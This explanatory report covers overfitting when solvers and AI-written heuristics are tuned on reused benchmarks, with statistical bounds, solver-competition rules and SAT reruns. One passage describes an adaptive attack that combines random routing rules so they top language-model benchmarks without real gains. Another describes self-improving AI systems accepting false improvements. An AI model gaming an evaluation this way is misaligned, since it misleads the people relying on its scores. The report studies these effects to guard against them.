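| Collection | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each instance |
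|---|---|---|
| Set Cover | 25.67% | 26.53% |
| Independent Set | 1.84% | 9.45% |
| Neural-network verification | 6.12% | 37.84% |
| Load Balancing | 5.59% | 25.08% |
| MIPLIB 2017 | 0.67% | 34.66% |

One configuration captures nearly all of the possible gain on Set Cover, while the best single configuration on MIPLIB is hardly better than the default. But Li and colleagues' MIPLIB row compares only two configurations, so there may well be a better one.

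The right-hand column also overstates what a selector could achieve, because it is based on the best configuration for each instance, chosen after the runtimes are known. If two configurations were equally good and their runtimes varied by chance, picking the faster run on each instance would still produce a saving, even though a selector would have nothing to learn.

The best real selector saved only 2.69% on MIPLIB problems outside the training set. A perfect choice would have saved about 10% on those problems, compared with the 35% in the table. The best selector also relied on information from the early stages of solving. When Li and colleagues gave five models only hand-made features that are available before solving starts, such as the number of variables, all five did slightly worse than the default.

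They also found a flaw in some tests on "unseen" instances. MIPLIB is small, so researchers enlarge it by adding copies of each problem with the rows and columns reordered. The copies are mathematically the same, but a solver may take much longer on one than on another. A nearest-neighbour selector appeared to save 9.58% when copies of the same problem were in both the training and the test set, but it saved 0.86% when all copies of each problem were in the same set.

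Another option is to tune for a single instance. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that reads the log of the solver COPT after each run, forms a hypothesis about what is slowing it down, and changes the settings to test that hypothesis. On the 240 benchmark problems in MIPLIB 2017, the agent's settings made COPT 1.58 times faster than the default on average, compared with 1.15 times for SMAC. The comparison was somewhat uneven because SMAC could change 6 parameters and the agent could change 42.

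Luo and colleagues measured each gain on the same problem that the agent had tuned on. The agent's tuning budget was ten times the default solving time, and a speedup of 1.58 saves about 37% of that default time per run. If the agent used its full budget, a user would have to solve the problem about 27 times to recover the tuning time. Few people need to solve an identical problem that often, so the tuning would mostly be useful for close variants, but the experiment did not test the settings on those.

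## Why does searching longer on the same instances inflate the score?

Selection bias grows as a search goes on, because every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky score. The bias is easy to calculate when the candidates are independent and fixed in advance, but harder to limit when each candidate builds on the scores of earlier ones.

### The best of 70 useless variants

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 400 instances and writes 70 variants of a solver, none really better or worse than the baseline. Each variant and the baseline get different results on 16 instances close to the time limit, and it is random which of the two solves each one. The variant's lead then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √16 = 4 instances.

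If the leads are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, a single variant has a 99% chance of leading by less than 9.3 instances. The chance that all 70 variants lead by less than that is 0.99⁷⁰, or about one half. The best variant therefore leads by more than 9.3 instances about half the time, and its average lead is about 9.5, or 2.4% of the benchmark. Its expected lead on 400 new instances is zero, because its luck on the benchmark doesn't carry over.

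Longer searches inflate the score further, but slowly. The best of 10 useless variants leads by about 6 instances on average, and the best of 1,000 by about 13.

Most searches include some candidates that really are better. Suppose the variants' true leads vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 instances, and noise adds a standard deviation of 4. The measured leads then have a standard deviation of 5, because the variances add up (9 + 16 = 25), and on average 9/25 of a measured lead is real. The best of 70 variants has a measured lead of 11.9 instances and a true lead of 4.3. With 1,000 variants, the measured lead rises to 16.2 and the true lead to 5.8. Searching longer makes the score overstate the lead by more, but it also finds a better solver, so the developer was right to keep searching.

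If the default is already hard to beat, the search can replace it with a worse variant. Even if all 70 variants are really 5 instances worse than the default, the best of them still looks about 4.5 instances better. This may explain the extra timeouts of the two local-search solvers in the SAT challenge.

### A limit that covers every candidate

A developer who doesn't know how noisy the scores are can still put a limit on the error. Score each candidate by the fraction of n independent instances it solves. For one candidate chosen before anyone has seen the instances, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured fraction is off by ε or more:

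$$P(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound. For k candidates it gives a total of at most 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score is within ε of the truth, including the winner's. Here are the limits for 400 instances and a 5% risk:

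| Candidates | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 |
| 70 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 |
| 5 × 10⁸⁶ | 50.4 |

The limit for 70 candidates is about four times the average selection bias of 2.4 points in the example, partly because the limit has to hold in 95% of cases and for solvers with any success rate. It also covers each solver's score on its own, whereas the example compared two solvers on the same instances, which cancels much of the noise.

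The last row covers all the possible settings of the SAT solver Riss-4.27. An error limit of 50 points is too large to be useful, since a measured success rate of 75% could mean a true rate anywhere between 25% and 100%. About 10,200 independent instances would reduce that limit to 10 points. For runtimes, the error scales with the range of possible scores. With a five-minute time limit, PAR-10 ranges from 0 to 3,000 seconds, so 10 points is 300 seconds, more than Lingeling's 168-second improvement on Circuit Fuzz.

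### Instances that come in groups

The formula assumes independent instances, but benchmarks often contain many from the same source. Suppose the 400 instances form 40 groups of 10, and the results on any two instances in a group have a correlation of 0.5. For n instances in groups of m with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho],$$

where σ² is the variance for a single instance. The extra term appears because each instance tends to err in the same direction as the m − 1 others in its group. Here the bracket equals 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the benchmark is only as informative as 400/5.5, or about 73, independent instances.

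If the leads of the 70 useless variants are correlated in this way, their standard deviation grows from 4 to 9.4 instances. The best variant then looks about 22 instances better than the baseline instead of 9.5. The union bound also weakens. It can be applied safely by treating each group's average as one observation, and with 40 observations the limit for 70 candidates rises from 10 points to 31.

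Adding more instances from the same groups hardly helps. With 100 instances in each of the 40 groups, the effective number of instances rises only from 73 to 79, whereas doubling the number of groups to 80, with 10 instances in each, raises it to 145. All this assumes that future instances will come from new groups. A company that will only face instances from the same 40 groups can treat those groups as fixed, so only the variation within each group matters.

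### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate chosen without reference to the test instances, but a configurator picks its fiftieth candidate based on the first 49 candidates' scores on those instances. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this problem remains even if the test set stays hidden and no test data leaks into training. Counting all 5 × 10⁸⁶ possible settings avoids the problem because the count includes every setting the search might pick, not just the few thousand it tries.

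In another made-up example, a developer has 70 programs that answer yes/no questions as if by tossing a coin, and tests them on 400 questions. The best one gets about 56% right by luck. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and builds a 71st program that takes a majority vote. After the reversals, the average program is right on about 52% of the test questions, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 63%, but it still gets 50% on new questions.

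The developer saw only 70 scores and none of the correct answers. The vote's score is still off by 13 points, more than the 10 points that the union bound would allow for 71 programs fixed in advance.

Allouah and Duchi tried a similar attack on four language-model benchmarks, based on one in Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015). They generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined promising rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a rule's score only when the rule set a new record for overall score. On average across the benchmarks, the combination took first place on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every rule that no earlier rule had matched or beaten on every task. The combination never came first on the held-out questions.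 These results show what deliberate exploitation can achieve, but the researchers leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

In the worst case, the number of test instances needed for k questions grows with √k if the questions are adaptive and with log k if they are fixed in advance. Going from 100 to 10,000 questions then takes ten times as many instances in the adaptive case, but only twice as many in the fixed one. Blum and Hardt's Ladder updates the leaderboard only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Submitters learn so little from these updates that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of instances needed grows only with log k.

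Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the union bound to self-improving AI systems by counting the possible histories of a search. If the search learns only which candidates the evaluator accepted, each sequence of decisions leads to one set of new candidates. With eight candidates per round and five acceptances in the first 199 rounds, there are about 8 × 10¹³ possible histories. The bound depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is 32, compared with 200 for the 5 × 10⁸⁶ settings of Riss.

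The REUSE method uses a sign test, which counts only the instances where the candidate and the current system get different results. A solver variant no better than the current system would win at least 13 of 16 such instances only 1.1% of the time, but among 70 such variants, at least one would do so about half the time. REUSE therefore divides a total error allowance of, say, 5% among all the comparisons that could arise, however the search unfolds.

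The researchers tested this on a small language model that repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 evaluation examples. Over 30 runs, a simple rule that took the best-scoring change in each round accepted about 390 changes. The researchers estimated from 50,000 held-out examples that 75 of these, nearly one in five, did not improve the program. Even so, the final programs were on average 7.04 percentage points better than the starting one, and the evaluation set overstated this gain by only 0.43 points.

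REUSE accepted no false improvements and reached almost the same final performance, with about three acceptances per run instead of 13. A simpler rule that split the 5% evenly among 1,600 planned comparisons also accepted none, but it made much less progress. That rule ignores adaptivity, so the experiment doesn't show that adaptivity caused many of the errors.

### How much data does theory require for tuning?

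Counting candidates doesn't work for a numerical parameter, because it can take infinitely many values. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) treats choosing an algorithm as a statistical learning problem. The theory that followed measures how differently the settings can behave instead of counting them.

For many algorithms, performance on one instance stays constant over a range of a parameter's values and then jumps. If each of N instances has at most t such ranges, together they divide the parameter's values into at most N(t − 1) + 1 ranges. Settings in the same range get identical results on every instance, so even infinitely many settings produce at most N(t − 1) + 1 different lists of scores. The logarithm of that number roughly takes the place of ln k in the union bound.

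Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, extend this idea to a wide class of algorithms using the pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number of instances on which the available settings can produce every possible pattern of good and bad results, with a suitable cut-off for "good" on each instance. If P is the pseudo-dimension and H is the range of the score, the error is at most a constant times

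$$H\sqrt{\frac{P + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

In a common case, P grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The result covers every setting at once, so it holds whether a person or a program does the tuning, no matter how adaptive the search is.

The guarantees can require enormous training sets. *Learning to Branch* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) studied branch-and-bound, the standard method for integer programs, which builds a search tree by repeatedly splitting a problem into cases. The paper tuned the weights given to different rules for choosing the next variable to split on. Its worst-case bound on the number of training instances needed grows with the square of the instance size.

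In *Refined bounds for algorithm configuration*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020) calculated how many training instances they needed to tune the commercial solver CPLEX on simulated auctions. Under the earlier worst-case theory, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 70 million. That theory allows for an astronomical number of performance ranges, but the actual instances generally had at most 1,600, and simpler functions with fewer ranges approximated their performance well. Accounting for this reduced the requirement to about 100,000. That is still the number for a single parameter, whereas Eggensperger and colleagues recommend 300 to 1,000 or more instances for tuning whole solvers on mixed sets.

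Portfolios need more data because the selector has more ways to fit the training instances. In *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* (2020), Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik prove that for N training instances and a portfolio of κ settings, the error can grow in proportion to √(κ/N), even with a very simple selector. For example, if the instances are divided into κ regions and the selector chooses between two settings in each, then with one training instance per region it can fit every instance separately without learning anything about new ones.

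They also tested this on CPLEX, again with simulated auctions. With 200,000 training instances, the search trees on test instances kept shrinking as the portfolio grew to ten settings, though the gap between training and test performance widened. With 100 or 1,000 training instances and portfolios of up to 20 settings, test performance eventually worsened as the portfolio grew.

*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes configurators with a different kind of guarantee. They sample settings and keep upper and lower confidence limits on the quality of each. The aim is to prove that the returned setting is close to the best one sampled, and that another sample is unlikely to be better. This helps a user decide when to stop searching, but the guarantee applies only to these configurators.

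All these guarantees assume that future instances come from the same distribution as the training instances. In *Learning to Branch*, a setting that was optimal for one distribution could produce far larger search trees on another. The sample-size bounds also assume a fixed family of algorithms with known parameters, whereas an AI agent can rewrite the algorithm itself. With 100 symbols to choose from, an agent could write about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 10,000 characters. For 400 instances, a union bound over all these texts allows an error of 760 percentage points, although bounds that are tighter for programs with short descriptions can be much smaller.

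### How often does longer tuning backfire?

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning, the loss from replacing good settings with ones that only look better, in data from seven large studies of machine-learning models. They divide this loss by the largest real improvement the search had achieved to get the relative overtuning. In the earlier example, the solver's held-out time fell from 1,000 to 650 seconds and ended at 700, so the search lost 50 of the 350 seconds it had saved, a relative overtuning of 0.14. A value above 1 means the final settings are worse than the starting ones.

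The analysis excludes the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the overtuning ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a ratio below 0.1. In about 10%, the ratio was above 1, which means the user would have done better with the first settings.

Overtuning was almost absent in one collection, FCNet, but in two others it occurred in more than half of runs and was severe in more than 15%. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on which studies contributed the most runs.

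To find out what drives overtuning, the researchers fitted statistical models to 14,400 random searches from one study, each covering 500 settings. The estimated odds of overtuning slightly more than doubled over the first three-quarters of the search, then levelled off. The odds were about half as high with 5,000 data points as with 500, and nearly 40% lower when each setting was scored on 25 different splits of the data instead of one. The type of model being tuned mattered even more, with the odds about five times higher for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, than for a simple linear model.

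Bayesian optimisation, the model-based approach behind SMAC, overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when it did. One of the two Bayesian optimisers tested found settings that generalised better than those from random search. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings.

These findings fit the calculations above, in which longer searches inflate the score but often still improve the result, although the findings concern prediction models and solver runtimes may behave differently.

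### Why practice often beats the worst case

Real errors are often much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. Allouah and Duchi recount that when researchers collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks, accuracy levels changed but the relative progress of the models largely held up. A study of more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, found little evidence of severe overfitting from normal use of the leaderboards. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, note that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

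One likely reason is that candidates resemble each other. Solver variants that share most of their code tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same instances. If the leads of the 70 useless variants have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the best one's average lead falls from 9.5 instances to 4.8. The union bound doesn't account for this similarity, so it still counts 70 candidates. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best. This has much the same effect as the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score.

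That second explanation works best when there is only one ranking. Allouah and Duchi warn that it weakens when developers see separate scores for many tasks, since a candidate can then be the best in many different ways. Solver developers often see such scores, because a benchmark run reports a runtime for every instance.

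## How do solver competitions guard against overfitting, and have their yearly gains lasted?

Much of the overfitting described so far comes from repeatedly scoring candidates on the same instances. The SAT Competition changes its instances every year, and recent winners have mostly stayed ahead of their predecessors on later years' instances too. The size of a winner's lead is less dependable. The 2023 winner was far ahead on that year's instances but behind the 2022 winner on every earlier set tested.

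### The SAT Competition's rules

Solver developers test their ideas on instances from past competitions, so a competition that reused only those would partly measure how well each team had tuned to them. Each Main Track team must therefore submit 20 instances that no earlier competition has used, under a rule that dates from 2017. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) explain in *SAT Competition 2020* that this makes most of the instances new to most entrants. The SAT Competition's current rules also require at least ten of the 20 to be of useful difficulty, meaning that MiniSat, an old solver, needs more than a minute on each and the team's own solver can finish within an hour.

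Under this rule, a team could submit instances that suit its own solver, so the organisers limit how many they use from each contributor. In 2020, they received 1,260 instances from 27 contributors, one of whom sent 393. They first discarded every instance that MiniSat could solve within ten minutes. From the rest, they randomly drew up to seven satisfiable and seven unsatisfiable instances per contributor. If that gave fewer than 14, they filled the gap with instances whose answers were unknown. After dropping a few at random, they had 300 new instances. They added 100 from earlier competitions, all from families that the new ones did not cover.

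The cap applies per contributor, not per type of problem. In 2020, three contributors submitted cryptographic formulas, and the final set included 34 of them.

Even a small quota can matter in a close competition. In 2025, the organisers used at most 20 instances per participant in a set of 400. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 instances and the runner-up 321, with PAR-2 scores of 2,265 and 2,423 seconds, a difference of about 159. An instance that one solver finishes almost at once and the other never solves shifts the gap between their averages by about 10,000/400 = 25 seconds, so seven such instances would be enough to reverse the result. Nothing in the results suggests that a team won this way, but the cap alone cannot rule it out.

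Main Track entrants must publish their source code, which makes it harder to hide a lookup table of known answers inside a solver. In 2020, closed-source solvers could enter only a separate No-Limits track. Froleyks and colleagues cite lookup tables as the reason for scoring that track only on new instances. The Main Track solvers also ran in the No-Limits track and took the same top places as in the Main Track, so the 100 old instances had not decided who won.

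The organisers also limit each person to four sequential solvers in the Main Track, and count a change of command-line options as a new solver. They introduced the limit to keep the computing manageable, but it also reduces selection bias, because a team with 70 variants has to choose among them before the competition instead of entering them all and hoping that one does well by chance.

Entrants may not submit pure portfolios, which combine core solvers written by different groups. Without this ban, a team could package several of last year's best solvers and add a rule for choosing between them. According to Froleyks and colleagues, the ban is mainly meant to encourage people to write new solvers. It therefore does more to define what the competition measures than to prevent overfitting.

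Finally, the organisers enforce the rule against wrong answers. In 2020, they disqualified six of the 64 Main Track submissions for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula. They moved another four to the No-Limits track because their proofs were invalid. Under these rules, the faulty Glucose settings from 2012 could not have won.

### What could the 2025 entrants have seen?

The 2025 Main Track combined three groups of instances:

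| Group | Instances | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New submissions | 184 | 73 | 89 | 22 |
| Unused old submissions | 116 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Anniversary Track submissions | 100 | 58 | 42 | 0 |

Only the first group was clearly new, and even there each team knew the instances it had brought itself.

Codel and colleagues do not define the other two groups. "Unused old submissions" most likely means instances that people submitted to earlier competitions but the organisers did not select. There were 960 of these from 2020 alone. Froleyks and colleagues describe the submitted instances as public after the competition, so entrants could probably have found many of them, but they had less reason to tune on instances that no competition had used.

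The Anniversary instances probably come from a special track in 2022, which marked 20 years of the regular competitions by running solvers on instances from earlier editions. If so, they had been public for years. The counts fit this explanation. The organisers already had answers for all 100 instances, and these seem to predate the 2025 results, because the table lists only 169 satisfiable instances while the winner solved 173. The first two groups also total 300, which would match the 2020 recipe of 300 previously unused instances and 100 from earlier competitions.

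On this reading, 46% of the set was new, 29% was available but obscure, and 25% was well known. Codel and colleagues do not report separate scores for the three groups, so it is unclear whether the winner's six-instance lead would hold on the 184 new instances. The reassuring check from 2020 used a set that was three-quarters new submissions.

Entrants also had to adapt to a new cluster with 30 GB of memory instead of the 128 GB they were used to, and several runs crashed after allocating 20 GB. The organisers had announced the change in advance, but it could still affect the ranking even if the algorithms stayed the same.

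### Competitions that reuse public instances

Two related competitions rely less on new instances. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition is for solvers that handle constraints such as 3x + 2y + z ≥ 4, where each variable is 0 or 1. According to the PB Competition's *Benchmarks selection* (2026), the organisers drew most instances at random from a large archive of past submissions, taking the same number from each domain where possible. The archive holds 20,906 instances for one of the two main tracks and 15,268 for the other. Entrants can study all of them, but overfitting 20,000 varied instances is much harder than overfitting a fixed set of 400.

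The organisers let each submitter contribute at most 5% of the instances, the same share as the SAT Competition's 20 out of 400. Nobody reached the limit in 2026. The organisers also removed duplicates by comparing the files' checksums, but this catches only exact copies and would miss reordered ones like those researchers add to MIPLIB.

The organisers also limited easy instances to 20%. They defined an instance as easy if every solver in a small representative group could solve it within a minute, and 35.5% of the larger archive met this definition. Instances that every entrant solves don't help rank entrants by number solved, so a benchmark full of them is effectively much smaller. The organisers did not check the difficulty of instances submitted in 2026. They had also planned to thin out long series of nearly identical instances, but could not identify the series in time.

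SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that handle logic combined with theories such as arithmetic, has a different approach to fairness. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) report in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* that the organisers took their instances from the previous year's release of a public library, so that all teams had the same chance to see them. For the main track, they excluded any instance that every solver had solved in under a second from 2018 to 2024. In types of logic with more than 600 instances, they included at least one from each new family.

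The organisers strip the descriptive information from each instance file and slightly scramble the rest to stop solvers from recognising the instance and looking up the answer. This works against lookup tables but does little against settings that suit the formula itself. The organisers also select instances using a random seed that depends on both numbers supplied by the entrants and the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index after the submission deadline, so neither entrants nor organisers can steer the selection.

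SMT-COMP also lets a solver built on another group's solver win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than the original's. For comparison, the 2025 SAT winner was about 6.5% ahead of the runner-up. The rule's stated purpose is to credit the original solver when the changes add little, but it also filters out many leads that could be due to luck. However, a derived solver with a real improvement of 5% cannot win.

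None of the competitions has a complete solution. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* (Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an October 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where organisers from 15 of them met. A panel there warned that benchmark sets often come from a few contributors or from areas where current tools already do well. Different mixes of instances produce different rankings, and repeated use of the same sets encourages overfitting. Malte Helmert said that in automated planning, where the challenge is to handle an unfamiliar domain, a domain is "effectively burned" for future competitions once it is public. The panel favoured rotating the instances and having entrants bring their own, but did not settle how to build a representative set that lasts longer than a year. Its members also expected old concerns about portfolios to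 return when generative AI writes all or part of a solver.

### Old and new solvers on the same instances

Yearly results cannot show progress directly, since both the solvers and the instances change. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) therefore collected winning solvers from 2002 to 2022, along with two solvers from the 1990s. They repaired the old code to run correctly on modern systems and ran every solver on the same machines with a 5,000-second limit. They wanted to test two prominent SAT researchers' claim that the field had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades.

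The original study used instances from six competitions. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) added more solvers and the 2023 instances in a later talk, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*. Here are the numbers of instances that some of the solvers solved, out of 300 for the 2011 set and 400 for each of the others.

| Solver | 2011 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
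| Limmat (2002) | 80 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 49 | 79 |
| SatElite-GTI (2005) | 156 | 135 | 83 | 118 | 148 | 110 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 178 | 112 | 184 | 190 | 141 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 187 | 162 | 196 | 205 | 176 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 217 | 179 | 228 | 237 | 181 |
| MapleLCM (2019) | 235 | 234 | 206 | 244 | 245 | 203 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 229 | 231 | 228 | 256 | 266 | 256 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 258 | 248 | 276 | 276 | 220 |
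| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 251 | 271 | 284 | 284 | 223 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 249 | 256 | 277 | 290 | 281 | 232 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 235 | 247 | 254 | 274 | 272 | 285 |

The long-run improvement is large on every set. Biere and colleagues found slow progress in most years, with bigger jumps every three to five years. They link one jump to preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search starts. They attribute a later one to a combination of changes, including local search and stronger simplification.

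The gains appear on both the 2011 and 2023 instances, at the two ends of the table. This largely answers the objections that newer developers could have tuned their solvers on the older instances and that recent competitions might select instances that favour newer solvers. The developers of the 2002–2022 winners could not have tuned on instances that were new in 2023, and the organisers of the 2011 competition could not have chosen instances to suit solvers from 2020. Biere and colleagues acknowledge as another weakness that they all take part in the competition or help to run it, and so have an interest in showing that it works. They have published their solvers, patches and data for others to check.

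The 2020 column exaggerates progress over MiniSat. MiniSat solved only 112 of the 2020 instances, compared with 178 from 2019 and 184 from 2021, partly because the organisers had removed all new instances that it could solve within ten minutes.

### Did each winner's lead last?

The same data allow a simple held-out test. A winner's lead in its own year suffers from selection bias, but its lead on later instances does not. This table gives each winner's lead over the previous year's winner in the reruns, in instances solved:

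| Winner | Lead in its own year | Lead on each later set |
|---|---|---|
| MapleLCM (2019) | 3 | 15, 8, 8, 14 |
| Kissat (2020) | 42 | 32, 31, 17 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 8 | 8, 3 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | −3 | 9 |

All ten leads on later sets are positive, which is good evidence that the solvers really were getting better. The leads are not independent, since the same solvers and sets appear several times and each set can include some old instances. Several are also small enough to be luck if taken alone.

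Kissat's large lead over MapleLCM shrank but did not disappear. On the 2021 and 2022 sets, Kissat solved more satisfiable and more unsatisfiable instances. On the 2023 set, it solved 22 more satisfiable instances but 5 fewer unsatisfiable ones, so its lasting gain was mostly on satisfiable instances.

The 2022 winner was based on the 2021 winner. It solved six more of the 2021 instances than its predecessor, but its developers had been able to test it on those instances. It solved three fewer of the 2022 instances, which were new to both solvers, but nine more of the 2023 instances. Results from a single new set were therefore too noisy to show whether the 2022 winner was overfitted.

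An older winner, SatElite-GTI, did less well. It combined a preprocessor with a version of MiniSat and won the 2005 competition by a big margin, beating MiniSat, which also competed alone. Across the seven sets that Biere and colleagues tested, including the one from 2002, SatElite-GTI solved 814 instances and MiniSat's 2005 version solved 821. Nearly all later winners use some form of preprocessing, but SatElite-GTI's own lead did not last, possibly because modern formulas are much larger than those it was designed for.

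Developers can also fit a solver to the competition's time limit. MapleCOMSPS, the 2016 winner, switches to a different rule for choosing variables after 2,500 seconds, half the usual limit. The switch helps it solve many of the 2002 instances soon afterwards, but makes hardly any difference on the recent sets. A user who stops the solver after ten minutes gets no benefit from the switch. Later versions alternate between the two rules at more regular intervals.

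### The 2023 winner

SBVA-CaDiCaL won in 2023 with a new version of bounded variable addition, a technique that shortens repeated patterns in a formula by introducing extra variables. In reruns by Biere and colleagues, it solved 53 more of the 2023 instances than the 2022 winner. It solved 9 fewer of the 2022 instances, even though its developers, unlike the 2022 winner's, could have tuned on them. It was also behind the 2022 winner on the sets from 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020 and 2021.

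The instances probably explain much of this. Several teams had been working on techniques for formulas with a lot of symmetry, such as pigeonhole formulas, which encode the impossible task of giving each pigeon its own hole when there are more pigeons than holes. Biere and colleagues suggest that teams submitted instances that benefit from these techniques, and ask whether requiring entrants to bring their own benchmarks caused a large bias. The cap per participant does not help when many teams favour the same type of problem. Of the 53 extra instances, 36 were unsatisfiable, which fits this explanation because pigeonhole formulas are unsatisfiable.

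Bounded variable addition cannot explain the whole lead, though. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 24 more of the 2023 instances than the 2022 winner did, although it was behind that solver on all the earlier sets. The 2023 instances therefore suited even an older version of CaDiCaL.

SBVA-CaDiCaL also solved more instances than the 2019 version of CaDiCaL on every set, including 29 more on the 2023 instances and 26 more on the 2020 ones. Its lead over the Kissat solvers, however, was specific to the 2023 instances. It is hard to know how much of the improvement over the 2019 version came from the new technique and how much from four years of other changes to the solver.

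This is a different problem from tuning on the test set. SBVA-CaDiCaL's developers could not have seen most of the 2023 instances, and the solver was better on them, but that does not show it was the best choice for other types of formula.

### New solvers on an old computer

Old solvers may also look worse than they were because developers design solvers for the hardware of their time. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared three solvers from 1996–2003 with three from 2016–2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. They used 200 instances, a 15-minute limit and 512 MB of memory.

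| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. If a user could always pick the best of a group's three solvers for each instance, both groups would solve 124.

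MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer and the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. The researchers suspect that its developers tuned it heavily for modern hardware. If so, this is overfitting that changing the instances cannot reveal, though it does no harm to someone with a modern computer.

The instances came from competitions up to about 2012, and researchers had widely used them for tuning, which could have helped the newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues chose this set partly because many recent instances were too large for the old machine.

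More seriously, they did not check the answers. Biere and colleagues found that zChaff and Grasp both declared a particular unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, zChaff within a tenth of a second. They also found other contradictory answers in both groups. False answers might partly explain Grasp's strange result, since a solver that quickly gives a wrong answer gains little from a faster computer. On the museum's 2011 instances, Grasp solved only 35, while a 2001 version of Chaff solved 103. The exact totals are therefore doubtful, but Biere and colleagues argue that correcting the answers makes the newer solvers look much better.

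### Gains outside the competition

The competition gives a solver one formula at a time, but many applications call a solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared the winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat in one such application, maximum satisfiability. The goal there is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The newer solvers were better than MiniSat on only two families of instances.

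Newer solvers can still be better when called repeatedly. In a later study, CaDiCaL was far ahead of MiniSat at finding variables that have the same value in every solution. Results were mixed for another application, solving formulas about fixed-width binary numbers. Bruno Dutertre found that solvers from 2019 had improved on MiniSat, but the solver that placed second in the competition came seventh in his tests.

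## Do solvers and heuristics written by AI agents work on new instances?

Solvers and heuristics written by AI agents usually work on new instances from the same sources as those used in the search. Agent-written SAT solvers have beaten competition winners on instances their agents never trained on. Evidence on unfamiliar kinds of instance is more limited and mixed. One set of evolved SAT heuristics brought modest gains on three new families, while most evolved bin-packing heuristics generalised worse than simple old rules.

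### How SATLUTION rewrites a solver

SATLUTION is a system from the chip company NVIDIA that edits whole solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, started it from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition. Two Claude models share the work, one planning the changes and the other writing the code. A cycle goes roughly like this:

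1. The planning agent studies the code, the latest scores and the record of past failures, then proposes changes.
2. The coding agent edits the solver and writes down what it changed and why.
3. The system compiles the solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. It runs the solver on harder formulas with known answers and checks every assignment and every proof. Any mistake sends the code back for repair.
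5. A solver that passes runs on all 400 instances from the 2024 competition, with 800 machines sharing the work. If it beats the current champion, it replaces it.

The agents see how many satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances the solver finished, how many it finished within each of several shorter time limits, and how much memory it used. Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 cycles because they wanted a generally better solver rather than tricks for lowering that score.

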